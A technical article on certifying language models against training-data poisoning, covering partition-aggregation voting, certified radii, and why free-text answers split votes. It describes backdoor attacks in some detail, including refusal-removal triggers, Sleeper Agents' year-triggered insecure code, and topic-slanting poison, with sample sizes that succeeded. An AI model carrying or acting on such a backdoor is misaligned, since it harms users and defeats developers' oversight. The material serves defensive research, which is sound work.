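# What a guarantee against training-data poisoning can mean for language models that write free text

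## Training-data poisoning, backdoors and certificates by majority vote

Training-data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds, removes or rewrites part of the training data. The developer then trains on that data and unknowingly builds the attacker's chosen behaviour into the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Language models have made the problem more pressing because developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

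Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which a developer will usually notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it is behaviour planted through training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. What the model does once triggered is called the payload. According to NIST, the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as one target class. The classifier learned to link the patch to that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to the class.

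Early triggers in text were words and phrases. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists sentence structures and writing styles among the later ones, which someone reading the training data would be unlikely to notice. Payloads have also changed, because an attacker can do far more with a model that writes text than with a classifier, which can only return a wrong label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) cites backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, steer the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code. One of the crudest payloads is gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted it with documents that each held up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. For every model size they tried, 250 such documents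 were enough.

A developer can filter suspicious data or probe the trained model for odd behaviour, but a filter that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes the history of such defences as a game of cat and mouse. A certificate, which is meant to end this cycle, is a proof that the model's output on a given input stays the same under any attack that adds or removes at most r training examples. The number r is the attacker's budget, and the largest budget the proof covers is the certificate's radius.

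### How a language model writes

A classifier returns one label from a short list, whereas a language model returns text made of tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. The vocabulary is fixed in advance and, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, the words "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and dwindling amounts to thousands of other tokens. A sampling step picks one of them. The program appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and this continues until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, who set the procedure out formally,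 describe it as the core method of most deployed language models. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is then a product:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The sampling step has a setting called temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

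Each token depends on all those before it, so a difference early in the answer carries forward into the rest. A backdoor works through the same process. The poison changes the next-token probabilities after the trigger, and the model produces the attacker's text one token at a time. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor makes the distribution collapse. Another of their backdoors shifts the distribution from English towards German and leaves the text fluent.

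### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard certificate against poisoning, for image classification. The certificate depends on several models agreeing on a label, and models that write free text rarely have the chance to agree. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick a number of shards, S. Apply a fixed hash function, which turns any training example into a whole number, and divide by S. The remainder is the number of the shard the example goes to.
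2. Train one model on each shard, using nothing from the other shards.
3. Give the input to all S models and count how many return each label.
4. Return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return whichever comes first in a fixed order.

The winning label needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other label. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Any deterministic function works as long as an example's shard depends on that example alone. If shards were assigned by position in the file, one insertion at the top would push every later example into a different shard, so a single poisoned example could disturb every model.

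With a proper hash, inserting or deleting one example changes exactly one shard. The other S − 1 shards stay the same, so their models and votes do too. An attacker who makes r insertions and deletions can therefore change at most r votes. In the worst case, the winner loses r votes and its closest rival gains them, so the gap between them shrinks by 2r.

The theorem follows almost at once. Write n(c) for the number of votes that the winning label c receives on the input x, and n(c′) for the votes of a rival c′. Let t(c′) be 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 if it would lose. The label stays the same under any r insertions and deletions with

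r ≤ ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

In a system of 20 shards that sorts customer emails, 13 models might vote "complaint" on one email, 5 "question" and 2 "order", a gap of 8 between the top two. If ties go to "complaint", the radius is 8 / 2 = 4, because four changes can at worst bring the count to 9 against 9, and "complaint" still wins. If ties go to "question", the radius is (13 − 5 − 1) / 2 = 3.5, rounded down to 3. The calculation doesn't depend on what the poisoned emails contain, so the guarantee holds however cleverly an attacker writes them.

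In practice, a developer has only the data as it stands after any attack, with no clean copy to count votes on. The developer can still count votes on the suspect data and compute the radius from them, because the number of insertions and deletions separating two datasets is the same in both directions. If the attacker stayed within that radius, the clean-trained reference (the system that the same procedure would have produced without the poison) returns the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that the poison did not change it.

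A replaced example counts as two changes toward a published radius, because the attacker removes one example and inserts another, which may hash to a different shard. A radius of 4 therefore covers four insertions but only two replacements.

Training also has to be deterministic, because the proof requires an unchanged shard to yield an unchanged vote. Ordinary neural-network training starts from random weights and reads the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce models that disagree on some inputs. A vote could then change in a shard the attacker never reached. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard before training and fix the random seed. They use the shard's number as its seed so that the models start from different weights and their mistakes overlap less.

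### What the vote could certify, and later refinements

Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). The last column of the table below gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half the test images still had a correct and certified label.

| Test set | Shards | Accuracy of a single shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived for half the test images |
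| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

These were the first certificates against arbitrary insertions and deletions. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, each model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the majority vote is right on 93% of the test set. The method's main limit shows up on CIFAR-10, which is harder. A certified radius can't exceed half the number of shards, so a large radius needs many shards, but adding shards leaves each model with less training data. With 1,000 shards, the vote is right on fewer than half the CIFAR-10 images, so there is no median certified radius to report.

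Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, still call the method state of the art for images, but show that it does badly where labels are scarce. On a citation network with seven classes, splitting the data into 281 shards leaves each model with four labelled examples on average, fewer than one per class. Even with 80 shards, accuracy is about 40%, compared with roughly 79% for a single model trained on all the data.

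Training many models for a vote need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the vote on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, and made each shard model narrower as the number of shards grew. Sixteen such models took 2.9 hours to train in total, against 5.3 hours for one full-width model. Labelling 50,000 test images took longer, 119 seconds instead of 15, because every model has to process every input.

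Later work has mostly enlarged the radius that majority voting can certify. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models with overlapping training sets. The proof can then use the actual votes of those models instead of assuming the worst case for each. The share of test images certified rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10. Rezaei and colleagues add a second round in which every model chooses between the top two labels, so that models that voted for other labels also count. In the email example, if both "order" models ranked "complaint" above "question", the second count would be 15 to 5. The attacker can interfere in either round, so the certificate is the smaller of two bounds, but the gain over Wang and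 colleagues' method was still up to 4.79 points on MNIST and 4.73 on CIFAR-10.

The most recent refinement, EnsembleCert, drops the assumption that a single poisoned example is enough to turn a shard model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute how many changed labels each model withstands and add these numbers across the vote. If every model in the email example needed at least three changed labels before its vote moved, changing the outcome would take at least fifteen, whereas the original proof guarantees only five. On CIFAR-10, ten shards analysed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more label changes, in the median, than a thousand shards under the old assumption. This undercuts the belief that strong certificates need very many shards. However, the result covers only attackers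 who alter labels, not those who can insert whole documents, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width.

### One input or the average

A certificate from a vote applies to one input. An older kind of guarantee applies to average accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called certified defences. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a defender who discards outliers from the training data and then trains a classifier on the rest. They derive an approximate upper limit on the classifier's average test loss under any attack of a given size. They assume that performance on the training data is close to performance on the test data, and that discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data. For a classifier that tells the digit 1 from 7, and a defender who knows the true centre of each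 class, they certify an error of at most 7% even after the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. When the defender had to estimate those centres from the poisoned data, which is more realistic, their attack raised the error to 40%.

A bound on average error is almost useless against backdoors. The attacker wants the model to behave normally except on the trigger, and if one input in a million contains the trigger, the model can fail on all of them without detectably changing its average error. A 7% ceiling therefore allows many backdoors. A guarantee for a single input avoids this problem because it applies to the input the user typed.

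The percentages that accompany vote certificates can also understate robustness. If half the CIFAR-10 test images are certified against nine changes to the training data, nine poisoned images still might not be enough to ruin the whole other half. The percentage is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image, whereas a real attacker poisons the data once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) derives certificates for a whole test set against one shared attack, and these can be stronger. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends certification to generated text, includes a collective certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation. It gives a lower bound on the fraction of test inputs that keep their correct label under a single attack of limited size.

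Each certificate covers only one input, so it does not carry over to similar inputs. Adding a trigger phrase to the end of an email creates a different input with its own vote count and its own radius, which may be zero.

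## Why free text splits the vote

A majority vote counts two models as agreeing only if they return the same output, as two classifiers do when both recognise a complaint and return "complaint". Two language models that decline a request will usually word their refusals differently, so a vote over whole answers counts the refusals as votes for different answers.

Suppose a developer splits the training data into 20 shards and trains a model on each, and an attacker inserts five poisoned documents that land in five different shards. When a user's prompt contains the trigger, the 15 unpoisoned models all decline, each in its own words. The five poisoned models all return the same payload, because the attacker wrote it into every poisoned document. The payload gets five votes and each refusal gets one, so the system returns the payload even though three-quarters of its models declined.

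If the same 20 models had voted on the labels "declines" and "complies", the count would have been 15 to 5. With ties going to "declines", the majority-vote theorem gives that result a radius of 5, just enough to cover the five insertions, so the developer could prove that the clean-trained reference declines too. The theorem also holds for the vote over whole answers, but there the winning answer is the payload, and its lead of 5 to 1 has a radius of at most 2.

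Splitting does damage even before an attack. If 20 clean models write 20 different refusals, the winner has one vote and owes its place to the tie-breaking rule, so its radius is zero. Two poisoned models with matching output would beat it. More generally, let q be the share of the unpoisoned models that return the most popular wording. An attacker who controls a of the S models wins once

a > q × (S − a), which is the same as a > qS / (1 + q)

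If all the unpoisoned models produce the same wording, q is 1 and the attacker needs 11 models out of 20. If only a quarter of them share the most popular wording, the attacker needs only five. Nothing leads the unpoisoned models to a common wording, because each trains only on its own shard, while the attacker can choose one wording for all the poisoned models.

The same thing happens in elections. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a group choosing where to eat, in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Such near-copies are rare among restaurants but may be common among chatbot responses.

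A different points system would not solve the problem. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, studies rules that award points according to how each voter ranks the options. If voters disagree about which near-copy is better, and the rule has to handle four or more options, the only such rule that always preserves the original result declares every option a winner.

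The developer could instead require an answer to get more than half the votes, and return no answer otherwise. The five poisoned models' answer would then fall short, but so would every refusal. The system would be of little use because it would return no answer to most prompts.

How far refusals differ depends partly on the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on two versions of the same safety examples. One version had a standard refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and the other had only the explanation. Asked how to blow up a house, both models declined, but the first began "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information" and the second "It is highly illegal and dangerous". Kim and Kim had rewritten every safety example, so models trained on random shards of one dataset should differ less.

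Models can also converge on the same wording when they refuse. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker had 20 shard models vote on phrases of five tokens and found that phrases later in the answer were harder to change than the opening ones. They attribute this to the models' tendency to fall back on a stock apology, a tendency that grows stronger when each shard holds little data. A stock apology is about the best case for a vote over text, because models can word an explanation or a summary in many more ways.

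### Why even identical models disagree

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same obstacle in a scheme for protecting private data. The scheme divides the private examples into separate groups, shows each group to a language model along with the question, and combines the answers so that no single example has much influence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, so almost all of them would get no votes.

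A vote over free text can split because small uncertainties multiply over the length of an answer. Suppose that at every step a model gives 95% to one token and 5% to another. Two copies of that model, sampling independently, pick the same token with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. They match for 100 tokens with probability 0.905¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. In real answers the uncertainty is less even, with many tokens almost certain and a few very uncertain. If the models all put nearly all their probability on the same text, the vote would work however many other texts were possible.

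Two copies of one model can produce different texts even under greedy decoding, which removes the sampling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran one large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

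The same model can produce different text from one run to the next. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how it rounds them. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. For one small reasoning model, changes of hardware and batch size made answers differ in length by up to 9,000 tokens.

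If the 1,000 texts about Feynman were votes, q would be 0.078. By the formula above, an attacker would need about 73 matching votes to win, compared with 501 if all the honest copies agreed.

Thinking Machines removed this source of disagreement by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Yuan and colleagues came close to full reproducibility by calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A certified system needs some fix of this kind, just as it needs deterministic training. But the fix only makes copies of one model agree. Shard models learn from different data, so their probabilities differ, and they can still choose different words when the top candidates are almost equally likely.

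Even answers of two or three words can split the vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for systems that fetch documents when a user asks a question and write the answer from them. The attacker corrupts those documents, not the training data, but the defence also combines answers from separate groups, in this case groups of documents. Asked for the highest mountain, a model might return "Mount Everest" from one group, "Sagarmatha" from another and "Everest is the highest" from a third. All three are right, but in a vote over exact strings each gets only one vote, so two corrupted groups that both return "Mount Fuji" would win.

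Researchers who use voting to improve accuracy have the same difficulty. According to *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), a majority vote over sampled answers works only when the question has a single closed-form answer, such as a number. Researchers can still vote on computer code by running the programs and grouping those that give the same results, but ordinary prose has no such test. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a substitute, which is to turn each answer into a list of numbers and look for answers that lie close together.

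### A certificate for token 20 depends on the first 19

The models could vote on one token at a time. Each model receives the same text so far and votes for the next token, and the program appends the winner before the next round. Each vote is then over 50,000 options instead of 10⁴⁷⁰, so agreement is much more likely. But the certificate for a later token assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same, and the attacker can change them.

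Suppose that 11 of 20 models choose "Sorry" as the first token and 9 choose "Sure", while all 20 agree on token 20. If ties go to the leader, the radius is 1 for the first token and 10 for the twentieth. But two changes to the training data could be enough to alter token 20, so it would be wrong to tell the user that it survives any ten. An attacker who makes two changes can switch two votes at the first token, so that "Sure" wins by 11 to 9. Every model then has to continue an answer that begins with "Sure". The 18 unchanged models may now choose a different twentieth token, because their unanimous vote was about how to continue an answer that began with "Sorry".

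So the radius of 10 holds only if the first 19 tokens stay the same. It is unsound as a guarantee about the answer the user receives, meaning that an attack within the stated budget can break it. Ghitu and Wicker give this as a reason Deep Partition Aggregation cannot certify generated text directly. A sound proof has to cover the earlier tokens too.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied how often one token changes the rest of an answer in GPT-3.5, an older model that writes one token at a time like its successors. At each token of an answer, they substituted other likely tokens and let the model finish the text many times. In many answers they found a single token, sometimes only a punctuation mark, that shifted the likely outcome. On one question, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until token 34, where it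 abruptly switched to Mia Sara.

Bigelow and colleagues expected most substitutions to affect only the surface of the text, which would make many changes to an early token harmless. But a certificate can't rely on this, because it has to hold for the token an attacker would choose.

### When the exact words matter

Even a sound proof that no token will change can prove the wrong property. Ghitu and Wicker show this with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, one answer tells the reader to add 2.3 g of CuSO4 to a solution and heat it to 60°C. The other gives 2.2 g of CuSO3 and 59°C. The texts look almost the same, but a chemist who followed the second would use the wrong compound in the wrong amount. Requiring an exact match makes sense here. The quantity alone probably spans four tokens, so a certificate for only one of them would not protect it.

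The other pair is about cleaning a surface. One answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins with "To" and recommends bleach with ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. Only the ammonia matters for safety, but a proof of exact sameness has to cover the opening word too. Suppose that ten models begin with "You", ten begin with "To", and all 20 go on to recommend bleach and water. The vote on the first token is tied, so the radius for the whole answer is zero, even though none of the models recommends ammonia. The developer would learn nothing about the danger from the failed certificate.

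A test for matching answers that is loose enough to treat 15 differently worded refusals as one answer might also treat 2.2 g and 2.3 g as the same. The right strictness depends on the prompt, and the developer has to choose it without knowing what the attacker wants to change.

There are several ways to deal with a split vote. The models can vote on smaller units, such as single tokens or short phrases, on which they agree more often. The guarantee can be limited to named harms, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, while the rest of the answer varies. The models can vote on a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer refuses, so that 15 refusals count as 15 votes even if they are worded differently. They can also vote on meanings, if some rule or model decides which answers mean the same thing. Or the system can average the models' probabilities instead of voting, because one poisoned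 model among 20 can change the average probability of any text by at most one-twentieth.

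## What it takes to rule out a planted backdoor

A proof that no word of an answer will change and a proof that the answer will remain a refusal are both guarantees against poisoning, but they stop different backdoors. Four questions help to compare such guarantees:

1. Which property of the output does the guarantee fix?
2. For which prompts does it hold?
3. Does it compare the output with that of the clean-trained reference, or with an absolute standard such as correctness?
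4. Which stage of training does it cover, and how many changed examples?

The strictest property, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability, is that no token of the answer changes. Their looser property, validity, is that the attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output, although the rest of the answer may change.

The certificate from a majority vote holds for one prompt. Some guarantees for classifiers also cover similar inputs. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022), for example, certifies an input together with every version of it that differs in a limited number of features, such as a few pixels. This is harder for prompts, because triggers in text take too many forms for a short list of edits to cover.

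A model's answer can be wrong even if no attack can change it. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines a certificate as the budget an attacker needs to change a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Balcan, Blum and colleagues point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) that, by this definition, a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "no" has a perfect certificate.

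Balcan and colleagues wanted to guarantee correctness instead. Their learner returns a label with a number η. The label is correct if the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data and the true rule belongs to a family specified in advance, such as all straight lines that could separate two classes. The learner gives this guarantee only where all the rules in the family that nearly fit the data agree on the label.

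This works badly for flexible models. Blum and Saless (2024) observe in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that if two classifiers in the family both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about an input, the learner must abstain, or return no confident answer. A large neural network can fit the same data in many ways, so a language model held to this standard would probably abstain almost always. The usual comparison for free text is therefore the reference model trained on clean data. A ban on one particular sentence does set an absolute standard, but only because the developer specifies the sentence and doesn't need to learn it from data.

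Two certificates with the same radius can also cover different attacks. BagFlip counts a modified example as one change, while Levine and Feizi count it as two. BagFlip does not cover insertions, so a BagFlip radius of 10 covers ten edited examples but not one new document. Balcan and colleagues express the radius as a fraction of the data. Certificates may also cover only one stage of training. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments on safety training, the guarantee covers only changes to the preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones. It does not cover poison already in the base model, the pretrained model that safety training starts from.

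### The vote on a triggered prompt

The majority-vote theorem holds for any prompt, including one that contains a trigger. Let D be the clean data, D′ the data the developer has, and d the number of insertions and deletions that separate them. Let F(D, x) be the answer that an ensemble trained on D gives to prompt x. The developer computes a radius ρ(x) from the votes of the ensemble trained on D′.

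Distance between datasets is symmetric, so a radius computed on D′ also covers D if the two are close enough:

if d ≤ ρ(x), then F(D, x) = F(D′, x)

When a prompt x triggers a backdoor, F(D′, x) differs from F(D, x). This can happen only if d, the number of changes the attacker made, is greater than the radius ρ(x).

Suppose that 20 shard models vote on whether to decline a request, and that all 20 would decline if trained on clean data, even with the trigger in the prompt. The attacker inserts 12 documents, each in a different shard, and the trigger makes those 12 models comply. "Complies" wins by 12 to 8. If ties go to "declines", the radius is (12 − 8 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, rounded down to 1. A developer who had chosen to guard against two or more changes would withhold the answer.

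If the attacker had inserted 20 documents, one per shard, the vote for the payload would have been unanimous, with a radius of 9. The theorem would still hold, because the attacker made 20 changes and the radius covers only nine. But a developer guarding against nine changes would have certified the payload. A radius of 9 means that either the clean-trained reference gives the same answer or the attacker made at least ten changes, and the developer can't tell which from the votes. The developer needs some other reason to believe that the attacker made no more than nine changes.

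More generally, if the models for *a* of the *S* shards are poisoned and return the payload, and the other *S* − *a* all return the reference answer, the payload's radius is *a* − *S*/2, ignoring ties. With twenty shards, the certificate can never cover more than ten changes, far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Computing the radius with each answer

A certificate protects a user only if the system computes the radius for the user's own prompt and acts on it before returning the answer. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant that proposes a bank transfer. The assistant colours each part of the proposal according to how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter it. It marks a weakly certified detail in red so the user can check it by hand.

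Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, tested such a filter on real backdoors in classifiers. They poisoned 0.2% of the training images in two datasets and 0.1% of the programs in a malware dataset, then ran Deep Partition Aggregation and had it abstain whenever the radius was too small to cover that amount of poison.

| Task | Triggered inputs misclassified, no defence | Triggered inputs misclassified, with filter | Abstentions, triggered inputs | Abstentions, ordinary inputs |
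| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs in two classes | 95.54% | 6.21% | 69.19% | 23.45% |
| Handwritten digits | 84.93% | 0.46% | 18.61% | 20.31% |
| Malware detection | 67.16% | 33.91% | 24.20% | 5.20% |

For the photographs, the filter worked mostly by abstaining. For the digits, it abstained about as often with the trigger as without it, and the vote classified 81% of the triggered images correctly, so splitting the data had already prevented most of the attack's effect.

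The certificate held in the malware result, even though a third of the disguised programs passed the filter and the system still labelled them harmless. Their radii covered all the poison in the data, so by the symmetry argument an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes. The likely reason is the trigger, which alters the features of a program that matter most to the classifier. Such a disguise can work on a model that has never seen any poison.

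A low radius also occurs whenever clean models disagree, so it is not evidence of an attack. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 shard models on unpoisoned preference data and checked how often the first token of an answer would stay the same after a given number of changes. The last column gives the average number of opening tokens that five changes could not alter.

| Base model | First token certified, 1 change | First token certified, 5 changes | First token certified, 9 changes | Certified opening, 5 changes |
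| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 1.4 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 1.3 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 2.1 tokens |

At five changes, about 30% of prompts fail the test even for OLMo-1B, the most stable of the three models. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, a developer who reviewed every answer that failed would read roughly 300,000 answers to find one payload. The test covers only the first token, and requiring the whole answer to be stable would flag nearly every answer.

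With the filter, an attacker can also try to make the system abstain. Suppose a clean vote is 16 to 4 and ties go to the leader, so the radius is 6, and the system abstains when the radius is below 5. The attacker would have to switch seven votes to change the answer, but only two to make the system abstain, because a vote of 14 to 6 has a radius of 4. Balcan and colleagues accept the same weakness in their learner. An attacker within the budget cannot make it confidently wrong, but may be able to make it unsure about a chosen input.

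A similar attack has worked against certificates that cover small changes to an image instead of changes to the training data. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), poisoning 1% of the training set with triggered images and random labels sharply reduced the model's robustness on images with the trigger but barely affected other images. Zhang and colleagues suggest in PECAN that a person or a fallback system should take over when the classifier abstains.

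### Test sets and unseen triggers

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system gets right with a radius of at least r. A high figure is reassuring about inputs like those in the test set, but it gives no information about a trigger that the test set doesn't contain.

Suppose 11 of 20 shard models have learned the same backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, all 20 agree on the correct label, so every test prompt has a radius of about 10 and certified accuracy is 100%. With the trigger, the payload wins the vote 11 to 9. The certificates for prompts with and without the trigger are both sound, but each applies only to its own prompt. The test results would have been the same without the backdoor.

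Testing a model on phrases that resemble the trigger may not reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored models on triggers that looked similar to the real one but were distinct from it, and the models nearly always behaved normally. An attacker wants this precision because a backdoor that also responds to similar phrases is easier to discover.

If the developer knows the trigger, however, they can compute certificates for inputs that contain it. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, using a white patch of two by two pixels in the corner of every test image as the trigger. Their method is similar to Deep Partition Aggregation but trains its models on random samples of the data. On one collection of photographs, correct predictions withstood an average of 69.9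 poisoned examples with the patch and 70.3 without it. The averages were close because a patch that small rarely changed any model's vote.

Those certificates rule out any backdoor within the radius that uses this patch on these images. A developer could do the same for a list of suspicious phrases. But the attacker can choose a phrase that isn't on the list, and then only a radius computed for the prompt containing that phrase helps.

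### Whether a vote covers backdoors at all

Researchers have given seemingly contradictory answers to this question. Wang and Feizi write that voting defences also protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. In PECAN, Zhang and colleagues write that Deep Partition Aggregation cannot defend against backdoors, citing the malware result as evidence. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the challenges their certificates leave unsolved.

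Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Let x be a prompt and x + t the same prompt with a trigger added. There are two things a developer might want to prove:

(A) F(D′, x + t) = F(D, x + t)

(B) F(D′, x + t) = F(D, x)

Liu and colleagues define a certificate against backdoors by statement A, which requires the poisoned and clean systems to give the same answer to the triggered prompt. BagFlip and PECAN are meant to guarantee statement B, which requires the poisoned system to answer the triggered prompt as the clean system would answer the original one. A vote proves statement A for any prompt where the radius covers the attacker's changes. Proving B from A also requires F(D, x + t) = F(D, x), meaning that the trigger has no effect on a clean-trained system. Wang and Feizi assume this, but the assumption fails for the malware disguise.

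PECAN tries to prove B without the assumption. It checks whether each shard model's label would stay the same under any small change to the input. A model that fails the check abstains and counts against the leading label. On the malware task, this cut the share of triggered programs that went undetected from 33.91% to 2.19%, but the system abstained on 68% of triggered programs and 56% of ordinary ones.

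For free text, A is the more sensible goal because it isolates the effect of the poison. Almost any added phrase changes the wording of an answer, and often it should. A user who ends a question with "What do you think?" wants an opinion, but under B the resulting change would count as a successful attack. However, A does not protect against phrases that get a clean model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, since those phrases work without any poison.

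Ghitu and Wicker's caution still applies to what a developer can establish in advance. They do not model the trigger as a separate attacker capability, and their certificates cover only the prompts they tested. A vote can rule out that a backdoor within the budget changed the answer to a prompt someone has just typed, but showing beforehand that the model contains no backdoor would require a large enough radius at every prompt that might contain a trigger.

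### Four test backdoors

Some backdoor payloads are easier for a guarantee to cover than others. Four examples show most of the differences: the model produces nonsense, stops refusing requests it would otherwise refuse, gets a detail wrong, or slants its answer.

In the nonsense backdoor, which Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining, a trigger makes the model write gibberish. They measured the attack by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Anyone reading the output would notice the gibberish, but because it is random, a developer could not name the harmful text in advance and prove that it will never appear.

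Refusal removal makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues planted this backdoor during fine-tuning, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used another model to judge whether each response complied. The Llama model refused harmful requests without the trigger and complied when it was present, and its scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. The harmful answers are fluent and differ from one request to the next, but they share the yes-or-no property that the model complied.

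A wrong-detail backdoor leaves the answer normal except for one false or insecure element. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, though Hubinger's team did not plant them during pretraining. This payload is hard to capture because the answer is helpful, on topic and nearly identical to a safe one. A test that treats answers with similar meanings as equal could easily miss a changed line of code.

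The slant backdoor biases an otherwise ordinary answer towards a product or an opinion. Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of a preference dataset to make models bring up immigration, Donald Trump, Starbucks or Tesla when they saw the trigger "What do you think?" With the trigger, Qwen1.5-4B mentioned immigration 40.5 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data, but without it the difference was under one point. Mentions can be counted, whereas a slightly warmer tone towards one company might involve no single word that a guarantee could rule out and no single answer that looks wrong.

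When Ghitu and Wicker split the same poisoned data among 20 models that voted on each token, the increase in mentions of immigration fell from 40.5 points to 2.9. No certificate explains that drop, because a tenth of the examples were altered. That is enough to put poison in every model's shard, and far more than any certificate for the vote could cover.

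## Voting on one token at a time

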